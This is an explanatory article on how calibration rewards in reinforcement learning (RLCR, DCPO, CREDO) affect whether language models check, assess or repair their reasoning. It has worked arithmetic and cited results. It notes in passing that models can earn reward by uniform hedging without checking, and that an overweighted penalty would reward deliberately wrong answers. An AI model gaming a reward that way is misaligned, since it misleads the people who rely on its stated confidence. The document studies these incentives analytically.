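# Do calibration incentives during training make AI models check their own work?

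## Calibration, self-checking and hedging defined

A language model's stated confidence is the probability, written out with its answer, that the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. For example, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model marks 70% are right. Current models are often poorly calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses from each of three open models to every question in a mathematics training set. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high on wrong answers too.

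A calibration incentive is any reward or training label that encourages a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy. Several research groups have trained models with such incentives, and the models' stated confidence usually becomes better calibrated. The effect on their reasoning is harder to establish, because a model might improve its calibration by checking its work or by reasoning exactly as before and stating lower confidence.

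### One problem, three possible changes

A model might have a 60% chance of solving a maths problem but give its answer with complete certainty. Training could lower its stated confidence to 60% without changing its reasoning or its answer. This is hedging, which means stating lower confidence, or using vaguer words, without doing any more work on the answer. Training could instead lead the model to assessment, where it rechecks its answer and reports what it found, such as a step that does not follow, with confidence to match. Or it could lead to repair, where the model finds the bad step, redoes it and replaces the wrong answer with a right one.

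Self-verification, or checking for short, is further work that a model does, without outside feedback, to test an answer it has already reached. Assessment and repair both require checking, but hedging does not. Neither does abstention, where the model declines to answer, for example by writing "I don't know".

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows how much calibration, self-checking and hedging can differ. Five friends watched 15, 19, 25, 21 and 11 films. All five shared 5 of the films, three of the friends shared another 3, the remaining two shared another 2, and every other film was different. The task is to find how many different films they saw. The individual totals add up to 91, but this counts the 5 common films five times each, the 3 films three times each and the 2 films twice each. Subtracting the repeats (20, 6 and 2) gives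 63.

A model rewarded only for correct answers gave 91, with 90% confidence. A second model, whose reward also depended on calibration, subtracted the 20 but wrongly treated this step as also accounting for the films shared in the smaller groups. It gave 71, with 60% confidence. Its written analysis attributed the doubt to an ambiguous phrase in the question and missed the actual mistake, which was failing to subtract the repeat counts of those films. A third model was trained with the same kind of reward after first imitating written examples of uncertainty analysis. It gave 76, because it added the shared films back instead of subtracting them. Its analysis then identified that step as wrong, and its confidence fell to 30%. The answer stayed at 76 because, in the format that Damani and colleagues used, the analysis comes after the answer and can't change it.

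The 71 is close to plain hedging, with some text around it. The 76 is assessment, and rather good assessment, without repair.

### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, often a long one, before its final answer. To build one, developers start with a model trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then usually apply two further kinds of training.

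Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts by making each token in them more probable, given the tokens before it. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a common division of labour in which fine-tuning teaches the model how to lay out its reasoning and a later stage works on whether the reasoning is correct. But the fine-tuning examples can contain anything, including checking. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes a system for olympiad mathematics, lists 414,890 fine-tuning examples, of which 236,360 are traces of a model judging whether a proof is right. If a model has had this kind of training, researchers can't credit its checking to a calibration incentive without first ruling out that it copied the habit from the examples.

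Reinforcement learning does without examples to copy. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and the update makes the tokens of the better-scoring responses more probable. The usual scheme for reasoning models is correctness-only training, which researchers abbreviate as RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards): a response earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

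advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of ten responses are right, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right response gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. Stated confidence does not enter this calculation, so a wrong answer given with 100% confidence gets the same advantage as one given with 60%.

A model also earns more on average by guessing, even wildly, than by saying "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, and "I don't know" has a reward of 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove the equivalent point for benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. They give an example from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, in which OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and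 got more than three quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

A 0/1 correctness reward does not depend on the confidence a model states, so it pushes that number neither up nor down. Damani and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone, without requiring it to state a confidence. When they asked for one afterwards, nearly all the replies fell between 0.9 and 1. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration does not come out of a correctness reward, "so it has to be trained for". The best-known attempt to do so, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a penalty for miscalibrated confidence from the correctness reward.

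### Three measures, and a model that always answers 0.6

The penalty in RLCR is the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. On the film problem the three wrong answers score 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, a large improvement without a single correct answer. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

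p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and this is smallest when q equals p. A score with that property, whose expected value is best when the true probability is reported, is a proper scoring rule.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins of similar stated confidence, often ten bins. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

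AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead measures discrimination between right and wrong answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. AUROC depends only on this ranking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that raising all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged.

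A model that is right 60% of the time and states 0.6 confidence on every answer has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one bin where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. Each right answer has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one 0.6² = 0.36, so the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example and concludes that a model whose language hedges everything equally gives its user no signal.

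The same arithmetic gives the figures for some other models that start from 60% accuracy.

| What the model does | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 1.0 on every answer | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| States 0.6 on every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| States 0.9 on half its answers and 0.3 on the other half, and is right at those rates | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
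| Repairs half its wrong answers, then states 0.8 on every answer | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

To move from the top row to the second, a model needs only to know its average accuracy. That step eliminates the calibration error and cuts the Brier score by two fifths. The bottom row shows that a model can correct many errors and still have an AUROC of 0.5.

Real models come close to these rows. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the correctness-only model of Damani and colleagues had an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are the figures of a model that is certain every time. On CommonsenseQA, an easier test, the same model was right on about 91% of questions, so its constant high confidence happened to fit, and its ECE was 0.09, against 0.30 for the RLCR model. The RLCR model had the higher AUROC, 0.73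 against 0.50, but a reader who looked only at ECE would conclude that the calibration reward had done harm.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar problem. On clean images, Qwen2-VL was 99% accurate, and its stated confidence looked as well calibrated as a signal taken from inside the model. However, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal signal.

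How high AUROC needs to be depends on the use. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical for factual questions. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### What would count as evidence

If training only teaches a model to hedge on every answer, its ECE and Brier score improve, but its accuracy, AUROC and amount of checking do not change. Wang and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model mostly shifted between a few confidence scores it used often.

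Assessment should raise AUROC, because a check that finds real faults separates wrong answers from right ones. But a higher AUROC does not show that assessment took place. Qwen2-VL already had a good internal signal of its errors, which its stated confidence did not reflect. Training that only connected such a signal to the stated confidence would raise AUROC a great deal, with no checking in the trace. A case for assessment therefore also needs a measure of checking.

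The common measure of self-checking is the share of responses that contain a check. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the confidence number alone, a form of supervised fine-tuning they call CSFT. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to judge the responses, and it found self-verification in 20% of them, up from under 1.5% before training. Other researchers count backtracking, the points in a trace where the model re-examines or redoes a step. All these measures depend on what counts as a check. The trace that ended in 76 films has a passage beginning "To verify", which goes through the groups of films, marks each count as correct and confirms the wrong total.

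Repair must raise accuracy, but higher accuracy alone doesn't establish repair, since the model may have become better at first attempts. *First Try Matters* (2025) tests for repair more directly by marking each successive candidate answer within a single trace as right or wrong and counting the changes from wrong to right. It finds that most reflections reaffirm the answer already there. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that roughly 85–95% of rechecks only confirm earlier work. A check that confirms a right answer isn't wasted, and it could even justify higher confidence, but only if the check would have come out differently for a wrong answer.

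The count should also include answers changed from right to wrong. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers by checking them after answering, and all five corrections were to formatting. Another model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Trace length is the easiest evidence of self-checking to measure, but also the weakest. Hard problems can produce both long traces and low confidence, with neither causing the other. Extra text can also be repetition. Jang and colleagues found redundant loops in some of their low-confidence responses. The text may also come too late to affect the answer. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model of Damani and colleagues averaged 249 tokens per response with 62.1% accuracy, while the correctness-only model averaged 92 tokens with 63.0% accuracy. When they told the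 RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis, its responses shortened to 113 tokens and its accuracy barely changed, to 61.7%. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 but stayed far below the correctness-only model's 0.37, so most of the gain in calibration did not depend on writing the extra text.

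## What a calibration reward pays a model to do

The RLCR reward adds one term to the usual 1 or 0 for correctness. For an answer with stated confidence q, it is

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which runs from 0 at zero confidence to 1 at full confidence. A wrong answer earns −q², which runs from 0 down to −1. On the film problem, at 60% confidence, the right answer of 63 would earn 0.84 and the wrong answer of 71 would earn −0.36.

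Over many answers, the average RLCR reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the expected reward for a model that honestly reports its chance of being correct is p². Damani and colleagues give a longer expression that simplifies to p². Under a correctness-only reward, the expected reward is p, whatever confidence the model states.

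### What the theorem guarantees

A penalty for miscalibration could lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose, because stating 0% confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong is perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward does not favour this. They show that, for any given answer, expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right, and that, among answers with calibrated confidence, expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

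The first part holds because the correctness term does not contain q, so the best q is the one with the lowest expected Brier score. The second holds because the expected reward, p², rises with p. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

The proof covers a wider family of rewards, in which a right answer earns a bonus λ and the penalty is any proper scoring rule S. At confidence p, the penalty is S(p,1) if the answer is right and S(p,0) if it is wrong. The correctness guarantee holds as long as S(p,1) − S(p,0) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, which is also proper, the difference has no upper limit, so no finite bonus preserves the guarantee at every p.

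The theorem determines which of the available answers to give and what confidence to state, but it treats each answer's p as fixed and leaves out any work that might change it. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that a written answer is either right or wrong, and that a probability in between reflects the predictor's limited information or computation. Checking is extra computation that might change p, so its value has to be calculated separately.

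### An honest number, then a check

The figures here and in the table below are illustrative calculations from the RLCR formula, not experimental results. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20. If it states 60% instead, its expected reward is 0.6² = 0.36, a gain of 0.16 that requires no further reasoning.

Now suppose the model also checks each answer but never changes one. Half the time the check finds no problem, and the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.9. The other half of the time it finds a problem, and the chance falls to 0.3. If the model states these chances as its confidence, its expected reward is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.3² = 0.45, 0.09 more than without the check.

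The 0.09 gain is the variance of the updated confidence, since both values lie 0.3 from their average of 0.6. The gain equals the variance for any check that doesn't change the answer, because the average of p² exceeds the square of the average p by the variance. RLCR therefore rewards a check in proportion to how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and a check that every answer would pass adds nothing to the expected reward. With a correctness-only reward, even the informative check adds nothing, because accuracy stays at 60%.

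| What the model does | Accuracy | Correctness-only reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1.0 on every answer | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| States 0.6 on every answer | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Checks, keeps every answer, states 0.9 or 0.3 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Checks perfectly, keeps every answer, states 1.0 or 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Checks, keeps the 0.9 answers, redoes the rest and states 0.7 on those | 80% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

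The fourth row shows the most a model can gain by checking its answers without repairing them. A perfect check raises the expected reward from p² to p, a gain of p(1 − p), or 0.24 here. A model that always claims certainty gains (1 − p)² by hedging, which here means stating its true average accuracy instead. At p = 0.2, hedging adds 0.64 and a perfect check adds 0.16. At p = 0.9, hedging adds only 0.01 and a perfect check adds 0.09. So under a calibration reward, a model gains more from hedging than from checking on questions it usually gets wrong, but can gain more from checking on questions it usually gets right.

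A model can earn the 0.09 in the third row without checking its work. It might tell its 0.9 answers from its 0.3 answers by the type of question, or from an internal signal like the one in Qwen2-VL. RLCR gives the same reward for that information as for the results of a careful check. If the model already has this information, a later check can add at most 0.15, the rest of the 0.24.

The HotpotQA results suggest that a model can earn most of the reward without any information about which of its answers are correct. The RLCR model's accuracy of 62.1% and Brier score of 0.21 give an average reward of about 0.41. With the same answers, it would have earned 0.39 by stating 62% confidence every time.

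### What repair earns

Repairing an answer raises p itself, so both RLCR and a correctness-only reward encourage it, but by different amounts. For illustration, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the expected reward by 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28 under RLCR and by 0.20 under a correctness-only reward. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.12 under RLCR and again 0.20 under the correctness-only reward. In general, raising p from p₁ to p₂ adds (p₂ − p₁)(p₂ + p₁) under RLCR, which is more than the correctness-only increase of p₂ − p₁ when p₁ and p₂ average above 0.5, and less when they average below it. The calibration term therefore strengthens the incentive to repair answers that are already fairly likely to be right and weakens it for answers that are probably wrong.

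Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an intuitive reason for this. It considers a firm that asks an expert which action to take and how well that action will turn out. The firm wants both the best recommendation and an honest forecast. The paper shows that every payment scheme that achieves both amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the shares are sold at a range of prices, the expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, which reveals how much the expert expects the project to be worth.

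The RLCR reward has this form. It expands to 2q × correct − q², where q is the model's stated confidence, which is exactly twice the corresponding part of the simplest rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer derive. The expected reward rises with q until q reaches p, the probability that the answer is right, and then falls. At any given q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, while under a correctness-only reward the difference is always 1. The two rewards therefore give the same incentive to improve the answer at 50% confidence. At 20%, the difference under RLCR is 0.4, so the model has less to gain from improving its answer.

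The same accounting shows how hedging can weaken the incentive to fix wrong answers. For a model that always states 100% confidence, expected reward rises twice as fast as accuracy. If its accuracy on some hard questions rises from 20% to 40%, its expected reward rises by 0.40, from −0.60 to −0.20. Lowering its stated confidence to an honest 20% instead is easy and immediately raises the expected reward by 0.64. After that, the same improvement in accuracy adds only 0.12, even if the model raises its stated confidence to 40% to match.

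In the last row of the table, the model both checks and repairs its work. It keeps the answers that, after checking, have a 0.9 chance of being correct and redoes those at 0.3, which brings them to 0.7. Compared with stating 0.6 on everything, this raises the reward by 0.29 under RLCR and by 0.20 under a correctness-only reward. The check alone accounts for 0.09 of the RLCR gain and the redoing for the other 0.20, so RLCR's whole advantage in this example comes from rewarding the assessment. A correctness-only reward encourages checking only because checking can lead the model to fix wrong answers.

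Where the check comes in a response also matters. In Damani and colleagues' format, the uncertainty analysis follows the answer, so it can increase only the reward for assessment. Their longer prompt even includes an instruction not to suggest ways of fixing the response.

### When checking stops paying

Economists have studied the same problem with human forecasters, who have to spend time or money to improve a forecast. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (Clemen, 2002) treats a scoring rule as a contract between a decision maker and an expert. It relies on the fact that strictly proper rules, under which only an honest report maximizes the expected score, reward expertise as well as honesty. Forecasters have a reason to become better informed because doing so raises their expected score.

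Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, calculate how large that reason is. In their model, a forecaster starts with a prior belief and can make an effort to see a signal that refines it. The incentive is how much the signal raises the expected score, and the forecaster looks only if this gain outweighs the effort. For the quadratic rule, which is 1 minus the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected score depends on the reported belief r through the term r², so the incentive is the variance of the updated belief, as in the check above. RLCR differs from the quadratic rule only by a term that depends on whether the answer is right. This term cancels when the answer stays the same, so rewarding correctness adds nothing to RLCR's incentive to assess the answer.

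Li and colleagues were motivated partly by peer grading, where students review each other's work and are scored on how closely their marks match the teacher's. If the average mark is 80%, a student can give everything 80% without reading any of it. A model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer does much the same.

Further checks usually add less to the expected reward than the first does. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who has to forecast tomorrow's toss of a biased coin and can toss it today for a fixed fee per toss. They prove that under any strictly proper rule, each extra toss raises the expected reward before the fee. But the increase shrinks. If we apply the p² of RLCR to their model, the first toss adds 0.028, the second 0.014 and the third at most 0.010. At a fee of 0.012 per toss,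 the expert should stop after two.

A larger reward also reduces the forecast error only slowly. Neyman and colleagues find that when the fee per toss is small, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the fee, so halving it takes a fee one-sixteenth as large or a reward sixteen times as large. However, tossing a coin is an imperfect model of checking. One good check of a calculation can settle whether the answer is right, but more tosses only reveal the coin's bias, not how a future toss will land.

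The main drawback of checking for a language model is that it lengthens the response. RLCR doesn't penalize length, but Damani and colleagues capped responses at 1,536 tokens in training on HotpotQA and at 4,096 in training on mathematics. A check that makes a response overrun the cap can prevent the model from giving an answer. Suppose a cut-off response earns 0. The check that raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.45 then has no net benefit if it causes 20% of responses to overrun. Damani and colleagues also reward correct formatting, which a cut-off response would forfeit. If that reward is worth 1, the threshold falls to about 6%.

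Some developers also subtract a penalty for every token, so a check is worthwhile only if it adds more to the expected reward than its tokens subtract. If the penalty for a check is 0.05, a check that moves the model's confidence from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3 is still worthwhile, but one that moves it to either 0.7 or 0.5 is not, because it adds only 0.01 on average. For an answer that is 95% likely to be right, even a perfect check adds less than 0.05 if the model doesn't correct wrong answers.

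In the HotpotQA experiment, the uncertainty analysis added 136 tokens per response, raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and lowered the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21. By a rough estimate, the two improvements together added about 0.02 to the reward, so a penalty of more than about 0.02 per 100 tokens would have outweighed this gain.

The economists' forecaster knows the scoring rule and decides beforehand whether a signal is worth its price. A forecaster who is sincerely certain of a wrong answer would expect nothing from a check and would not pay for one. By contrast, reinforcement learning scores the responses a model actually produces during training, so a check that uncovers a confident error is rewarded even if nothing in the model predicted that it would. Training can reward such a check only if the model produces one.

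### Rules that pay more for a check

A developer who wanted more checking could give the Brier penalty more weight. With weight k, a check that doesn't change the answer raises the expected reward by k times the variance of the updated confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correctness guarantee holds only for k up to 1. Above that, a model can increase its reward by deliberately answering some hard questions wrongly. RLCR uses k = 1, so it already rewards assessment as much as this type of reward safely can.

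There are also reasons to choose a lower weight. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which is about models that use tools such as web search, points out that under RLCR the lowest reward for a right answer and the highest reward for a wrong one are both 0, at zero confidence. The paper warns that this could make learning sensitive to the mix of training data, and one remedy it tries is a weight of 1/3. A right answer then earns at least 2/3, and a wrong one earns at most 0. By the same arithmetic as before, raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 now earns 0.17 instead of 0.12, but the check that was worth 0.09 is worth only 0.03. With the lower weight, a model gains more from repairing probable errors and less from assessment.

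Another option is to change the shape of the rule. Li and colleagues find the rule that gives the greatest incentive to gather information when scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and it is very different from the Brier score. In effect, the forecaster bets on whether the true chance is above or below the prior average. In one version for a prior of 0.6, a report above 0.6 scores 2/3 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A report below 0.6 scores 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Without a check, either bet has an expected score of 0.40. The check that splits 0.6 into 0.9 and 0.3 raises the expected score to 0.65. This gain of 0.25 is nearly three times the gain under the quadratic rule.

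Such a rule would be awkward to use in training. It gives reports of 0.7 and 0.9 the same score, so by itself it does not train a model to state its confidence precisely, although Li and colleagues note that a tiny adjustment makes honesty strictly best. It also has to be built around the prior average, which for a language model varies from question to question. When the designer doesn't know that average, the quadratic rule is a defensible choice. Its worst-case incentive is at least 1/32 of what any other fixed rule can guarantee. That assurance is weak, but it does not depend on the prior.

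In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) also judge rules by their worst case, and find that the best rule depends on how the forecaster learns. The quadratic rule is optimal in a setting that resembles estimation from large samples, where the remaining uncertainty becomes very small. The logarithmic rule is optimal when the forecaster learns from repeated yes-or-no observations, like coin tosses.

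Tan and colleagues describe all the smooth reward schemes that encourage both calibration and correct answers, including one that combines features of the Brier and logarithmic scores. If a model states confidence c, this scheme's reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which falls without limit as c approaches 1. They designed their schemes to shift models towards overconfidence or underconfidence, but the schemes also differ in how much they reward checking. The check that moves confidence from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3 raises the expected reward by 0.13 under this scheme, against 0.09 under RLCR. When an answer already seems almost certain, a check that moves confidence from 0.95 to either 0.99 or 0.91 raises it by 0.018, about eleven times the 0.0016 under RLCR.

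## How the training signal reaches the reasoning

A calibration reward scores a whole response, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. An RLCR response has four parts in a fixed order: reasoning, answer, uncertainty analysis and confidence. Developers choose which of these parts the reward trains, which determines how it can affect the reasoning.

The training signal can reach the reasoning in two ways. One is direct credit, where the update makes the reasoning tokens more or less probable, depending on the reward. The other is through shared weights. The same weights produce every token, so an update aimed only at the confidence number can also change the reasoning. This side effect may or may not improve the reasoning.

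### Reward on the whole response

RLCR trains the reasoning directly. It uses GRPO, which turns each response's reward into one advantage and applies it to every token, so the calibration penalty applies to the first line of the reasoning as much as to the confidence number.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right at 90% confidence, right at 60%, wrong at 90% and wrong at 30%. The RLCR rewards are 0.99, 0.84, −0.81 and −0.09, and subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.76, +0.61, −1.04 and −0.32. Training therefore penalizes the reasoning behind the confident error about three times as much as the reasoning behind the doubtful one. Under a correctness-only reward, both wrong answers would get an advantage of −0.5. If wrong traces that contain a real check tend to end in lower confidence, RLCR penalizes them less than other wrong traces.

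But direct credit does not separate good steps from bad ones within a response. Suppose all four answers are wrong, three at 90% confidence and one at 30%. A correctness-only reward gives every response an advantage of 0. RLCR gives the 30% response +0.54 and the others −0.18, so every token of the 30% response becomes more probable, including its faulty steps. The update is the same whether the low confidence came from a careful check or from chance. Over many responses, RLCR can favour checking only to the extent that responses that include checks also tend to state more accurate confidence.

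### Reward on the confidence alone

Damani and colleagues also trained a version in which the calibration reward did not directly train the reasoning. They started from their correctness-only model, used the Brier score as the only calibration reward, and masked the reasoning and answer tokens, leaving them out of the update. Without the mask, accuracy fell to zero under this reward.

On HotpotQA, the masked model's accuracy was 62.0%, about the same as RLCR's 62.1%. Its ECE was 0.08, far below the 0.37 of the model it started from, but its AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The masked model's stated confidence was close to uniform hedging, because its Brier score of 0.24 is what a model with the same accuracy would get by stating 62% confidence on every question.

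The masked model may have learned less because its reasoning received no credit, but it also started from the correctness-only model, while RLCR training started from the base model. Damani and colleagues suggest that the correctness-only model's outputs may have become too uniform for further learning, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. Both runs would have to start from the same model to isolate the effect of the mask.

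Even with a mask, training can change the reasoning because the weights are shared. Jang and colleagues, for example, observed more self-checking after training on the confidence number alone.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps both rewards but applies them to different tokens. In its method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence number. The correctness reward trains the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward trains only the number. The calibration reward can therefore affect the reasoning only through shared weights.

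The calibration reward rises as the model's stated confidence in an answer gets closer to a target, which is halfway between that answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the accuracy of the whole group of answers. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues include the group's accuracy because a single right or wrong answer is a noisy guide to the model's chance of success. However, their reward uses the absolute distance to the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. A model that can't tell which of its eight answers are right does best by always stating the median target, 0.875, although its true chance of success is 0.75.

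Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 when trained with DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 when trained with RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed the group's accuracy from DCPO's confidence target, accuracy fell to 58.7%, even though the reward for the reasoning had not changed. Shared weights could explain this drop, but so could chance, since the paper gives no measure of variation across repeated training runs.

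### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR loses accuracy because its two goals have conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights most improves performance on a goal. The researchers prove that the gradients conflict on any question where the model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

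Suppose a model gives a right answer with 90% confidence half the time and a wrong answer with 70% confidence the other half. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 80%. To raise accuracy, training should make the right answer more common, but to lower average confidence, it should make the wrong answer more common, because that answer has the lower confidence.

The proof measures calibration error as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, but it treats accuracy as fixed in the calibration gradient, although accuracy also changes in practice. If the right answer becomes 10 percentage points more common, accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and average confidence from 80% to 82%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22. In general, such a shift raises average confidence by the size of the shift times the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. That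 difference can't exceed 1, so confidence never rises by more than accuracy, and the gap never widens while the model is overconfident.

RLCR also scores each answer separately instead of comparing averages. In the example, the right answer has a Brier penalty of 0.01 and the wrong answer 0.49, so the calibration term itself favours the right answer.

The correctness and calibration terms conflict when confidence is low. At 30% confidence, for example, the calibration penalty is larger for a right answer (0.49) than for a wrong one (0.09). RLCR therefore gives a weaker incentive than a correctness-only reward to improve answers with confidence below 50%. The theorem of Damani and colleagues does not rule out this conflict, because it concerns which answer and confidence earn the highest total reward, not whether the same change improves both terms at every step of training. On hard questions,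 the calibration term can slow progress towards an optimum that both goals share.

The benchmark results partly fit this account. When Ma and colleagues had both models state a confidence, the RLCR model was more accurate than the model trained only on correctness on the three benchmarks where both were right more than half the time. On MATH-500, for example, it scored 90.2% against 88.0%. It was less accurate on the two harder benchmarks, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 24.1% against 28.3% on AIME 2025. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to one or two problems.

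*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reran the same methods on Qwen3-8B with three random seeds. RLCR averaged 68.2% on mathematics, against 70.6% for correctness-only training, and again lost most on AIME 2024 and 2025. But in single runs with smaller models, RLCR did slightly better at 4 billion parameters (66.3% against 66.0%) and clearly better at 1.7 billion (49.4% against 46.0%). If low confidence were the main cause of RLCR's losses, the smaller models should have lost more, because they solved fewer of the problems.

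Ma and colleagues also trained a version of DCPO without the separation. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258, which they attribute to interference between the gradients. But RLCR also combines the two goals, and its ECE was only 0.139, so combining them cannot be the whole explanation.

### A confidence read from the network

In DCPO and RLCR, the model writes its confidence as text, and training rewards the better numbers among those it happens to write. CREDO, the method that *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* introduces, reads the confidence from the network instead. The vocabulary has two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. At the point where the number would appear, the confidence is

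c = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

This value varies smoothly with the weights, so the training algorithm can calculate how to change each weight to bring c closer to its target, which is the same mixture that DCPO uses.

The calculation runs back through the network's processing of the whole trace. It can change how the network interprets the reasoning it has already written, but it doesn't directly credit the network for writing it. A separate reward, based on how close c is to the target, trains the uncertainty analysis, and the correctness reward trains the reasoning and answer.

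CREDO also uses the confidence to adjust how strongly the correctness reward acts on the reasoning. The adjustment depends on surprise, the distance between the confidence and the outcome. In the coding experiments, the weight on each response is

1 + 0.5 × (its surprise − the group's average surprise)

with limits at 0.5 and 2. If the average surprise is 0.4, a wrong answer at 90% confidence gets a weight of 1.25, so training pushes down its reasoning 25% harder. Because the weight is always positive, it can't turn a penalty for wrong reasoning into a reward, as RLCR can.

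The table gives the results of the three-seed comparison on Qwen3-8B.

| Method | How calibration reaches the reasoning | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | No calibration signal | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | Direct credit | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | Shared weights | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |
| CREDO | Shared weights and surprise weighting | 75.2% | 0.103 | 60.0% | 0.064 |

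DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR, but its calibration was worse on both kinds of task. CREDO did best on all four measures. In single runs without the surprise weighting, CREDO's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on code.

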